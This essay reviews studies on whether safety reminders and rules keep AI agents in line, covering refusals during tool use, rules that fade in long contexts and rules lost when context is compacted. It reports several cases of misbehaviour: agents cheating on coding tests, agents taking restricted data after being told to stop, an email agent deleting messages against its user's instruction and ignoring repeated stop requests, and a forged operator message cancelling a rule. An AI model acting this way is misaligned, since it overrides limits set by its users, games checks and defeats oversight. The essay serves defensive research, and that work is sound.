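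Opus 4.6 has the lowest figure in the table, but in Claude Code, protective text removed 98% of its failures to refuse malicious requests. A model can therefore follow one protective instruction almost perfectly and largely disregard another. Claude Code had two safeguards, including a detailed system prompt, so the greater amount of guidance may partly explain the difference.

A reminder's effect also depends on the type of risk. In the hospital study, the same reminders given to the same models removed 47% of failures in one set of cases and 32% in the other. A reminder can make a model look for danger without ensuring that the model recognises it. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the warning helped least when the agent had to notice that its information was wrong.

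Researchers have rarely changed only the wording of a reminder, so there is less evidence about its effect. *REDAgentBench* is the main exception, and its result suggests that specific rules work better. The hospital study was much larger and used three wordings, but it did not report them separately, so it does not show whether the wording mattered.

The remaining possibility is that reminders fail when obeying them would keep the agent from its goal. On an impossible coding task, a model that obeys the instruction has to give up on passing the tests. In a November 2026 test by the security lab Irregular, agents with reduced safeguards went on to obtain restricted data in 107 of 120 runs after a notice told them to stop, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

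Opposition to the goal can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Code's protective text also told the agent not to do what the user had asked. Training may account for the difference. Models learn to refuse malware requests, so the malware text reinforces what they already do. Training on coding tasks usually rewards passing the tests, so an instruction not to cheat works against a habit. This would also fit the weak results for the hospital robots, whose models rarely refused anything, and for Grok 4's honesty instruction, but it is still a guess because those results have other possible explanations.

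The impossible coding tasks are a fairly simple way to test how an agent's goal affects reminders. Researchers could tell half of the agents that reporting an unsolvable task counts as success, then run both halves with and without the instruction not to cheat, keeping the model, the risk and the wording of the instruction the same. If the instruction removed a much larger share of the cheating when an honest report counted as success, that would be good evidence that reminders are weaker when they oppose the goal.

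## Reminders in long runs and in everyday use

Most of the tests described so far lasted only a few steps, but agents often work for hours. A 60-token rule makes up 2% of a 3,000-token context and 0.06% of a 100,000-token one, and the share taken up by the user's original request shrinks in the same way. The model can still read both, but they compete with far more text. If the run goes on long enough, compaction replaces the old context with a summary, which may omit the rule.

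### More tool calls, fewer refusals

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image-reading models on harmful questions about pictures, such as a photo of a pickpocket with the question "How can I do this?" The 7,937 pairs of images and questions came from the MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe datasets. Each model answered once without tools and once with tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. The table shows the share of requests that each model failed to refuse, averaged over the datasets.

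| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.5% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| AdaReasoner | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.7% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |

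Every model did worse with tools on every dataset, and the average failure rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. Takehi and colleagues then looked only at requests that a model had refused without tools. With tools available, the model almost never failed on these requests if it made no tool call, but it failed more often after one call and more often still after two or three.

One proposed explanation for why models fail more often after more tool calls is that the tool output makes the harmful request harder to notice. But the models chose how many calls to make. A model that recognises a harmful request immediately has no reason to start using the zoom tool, while one that has decided to help will keep using it, so some of the trend would appear even if tool output had no effect on refusals. The content of the output seemed to matter little, since models failed about 34% of the time whether the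 zoom tool worked or just returned the original image.

An experiment that repeated the request gives better evidence. After an agent that had used a tool gave its final answer, Takehi and colleagues discarded the answer, showed the model the original image and question again, and asked for a new answer. The added text did not mention safety. They report that this reduced failures by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative figure, which seems likely, repeating the request undid about half of the increase in failures caused by tools. But the model also got a second attempt, and the experiment had no control in which it answered again without the repeated text.

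The result suggests putting a reminder just before the model commits to something, which in this test was its final answer. An agent that sends emails or edits files commits to an action with each of those calls, so a reminder at the end of the run would come too late. Repeating the request also helps only if the harm is visible in the request, and it isn't visible in a request about disguised malware.

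### Rules that fade while still in the context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. Near the start, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

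Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included the incident number every time. Of the four models for which Gamage had separate results for each rule, three showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost all the rules throughout.

This may be because when a model obeys a requirement, each reply gives it an example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no example. Most safety reminders are prohibitions, so they may be more likely to fade. However, refusal training might make a ban on leaking passwords last longer than a ban on bullet points, which it doesn't support, though Gamage did not test this.

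Repeating the rules restored compliance. Failures rose with the amount of text in the context, while the number of turns had almost no effect of its own. Spacing a harness's reminders by tokens may therefore work better than spacing them by turns or tool calls, because a single tool result can be as short as a few words or as long as a book.

Reminders may not need to become more frequent as a run gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift in long conversations as a random process that stays within bounds, rather than an inevitable steady decline.

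The wording of a reminder may matter more than its timing. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which four models played students with ADHD and gradually slipped out of character. Repeating the full character description reduced the drift by 35% to 38%, compared with 22% to 27% for a two-sentence reminder to follow it. Sending reminders only when a monitor detected drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule.

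A correction aimed at the specific behaviour that had slipped reduced the drift by 87%. The test favoured these corrections, because the monitor wrote them using the same ratings that determined the score. It also involved playing a character, which is not a safety task. But the result is consistent with *REDAgentBench*, where specific reminders had an advantage.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She had used it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. By her account, which Willison quotes, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

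The agent began deleting emails. Yue sent four messages from her phone in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of the AI company Kore.ai, says the agent deleted or archived over 200 emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the story reached the main stage of that year's Mobile World Congress.

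Yue herself blamed compaction, but that doesn't explain everything. She had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Compaction also can't easily explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. When she asked afterwards, the agent said it remembered her instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence against her diagnosis, because a model's account of its own past behaviour is unreliable.

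The rule that failed was an instruction from the user, not a reminder from a vendor. Trained refusals did not stop the deletions either, because deleting old emails is normal work for an email assistant. These deletions were harmful only because Yue had forbidden them, and refusal training on subjects such as malware and fraud can't teach a model what a particular user has forbidden. Developers can train models to ask before taking irreversible actions, but this would slow down users who do want their inbox cleared.

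### What compaction removes

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. No agent deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost. When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell by more than half, from 30 to 13.

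*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how well trained refusals compensate for a lost rule. Seven models each received a rule, did other work, and then got a request that would break the rule. None broke a rule while the full context was available, but after the context was compacted, they did in 30% of runs.

Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders. Violations of these rose from zero to 50%. The other four overlapped with what models learn to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and their violations rose by only 6 percentage points. Trained refusals were therefore a good backstop for general safety rules but not for rules that existed only in the context.

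The 30% figure depends heavily on summary length. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of runs. At 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate rose to 28%.

Compaction might remove the evidence that would trigger a trained refusal, even though it can't remove the refusal itself. For example, if an agent has read a spyware program and the summary calls it "the monitoring script", the agent may continue work it would have refused if it could still see the code. Chen's tests don't cover this case, because each request contained everything the agent needed to act.

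Asking for rules in the summary doesn't reliably preserve them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. They asked in the summary prompt for constraints that should persist, yet on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary, so losing the rules can't explain why they began.

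Keeping the rules outside the summary is safer. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rules to a list, which the harness added after the summary. In their tests, where each question had only two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

Chen added the original rule back after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Agents still completed 99% of permitted requests, so the repeated rule did not make them overcautious. But when a forged operator message cancelled the rule, agents violated it in 17% of runs. Rules in the system prompt did not need to be added back, because the harness did not summarise that prompt.

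After compaction, a vendor's fixed reminder has an advantage over a user's instruction because it can be repeated automatically. Claude Code's malware reminder came back with the next file read, whatever the summary had dropped. A reminder that appears only once does not come back this way. Vectara's reminder runs on a counter that restarts after compaction, which leaves a gap just when the agent may have lost its earlier rules.

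### Rates from everyday use

These experiments measure failures in situations where a rule applied, while the figures developers publish from real use are not usually limited to those situations. In the Fable 5.1 system card, for example, Anthropic reports that monitoring of its internal use caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

This doesn't mean that the model complied with restrictions 99.99% of the time. A completion is one output from the model, and in most completions there may have been no restriction to work around. The published figure combines two rates:

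workarounds per completion = (share of completions where a restriction is in the way) × (share of those where the model works around it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring covers 10 million completions and finds 900 workarounds, or 0.009%. If a restriction was in the model's way in 1 million of those completions, the model worked around it 0.09% of the time, but if only 3,000 involved such a restriction, the rate was 30%. Anthropic's figure is compatible with either rate. It also includes only the cases that monitoring caught, and it doesn't separate reminders from other kinds of restriction.

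The figure is still useful for estimating how often such behaviour occurs across all monitored work, but developers can't use it to determine whether a warning works when it appears.

The same system card reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors, but that result comes from simulated audits. None of the 10,040 malware reminders counted in Claude Code was attached to malware, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate either.

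The closest field data comes from Salle and colleagues, who examined 44 real Claude Code sessions that included at least one compaction. They found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether each one survived in the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second AI judge. The summaries lost only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but rarely what the user told it not to touch.

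This study counts each instruction a user gave, which is the right starting point for a compliance rate. But it measures whether the agent retained the instruction, not whether it obeyed. An agent can break a rule it still has, or happen to follow one it has lost.

No developer appears to have published how often agents follow safety reminders in real use. A harness could record every reminder it adds, and reviewers could then check a sample to see whether the warning applied and what the agent did next. Needless refusals would be fairly easy to measure because most reminders appear in harmless work. Compliance in dangerous cases would be much harder to measure because those cases are rare. If one reminder in 10,000 accompanied a malicious file, a sample of a million reminders would contain only about 100 relevant cases.
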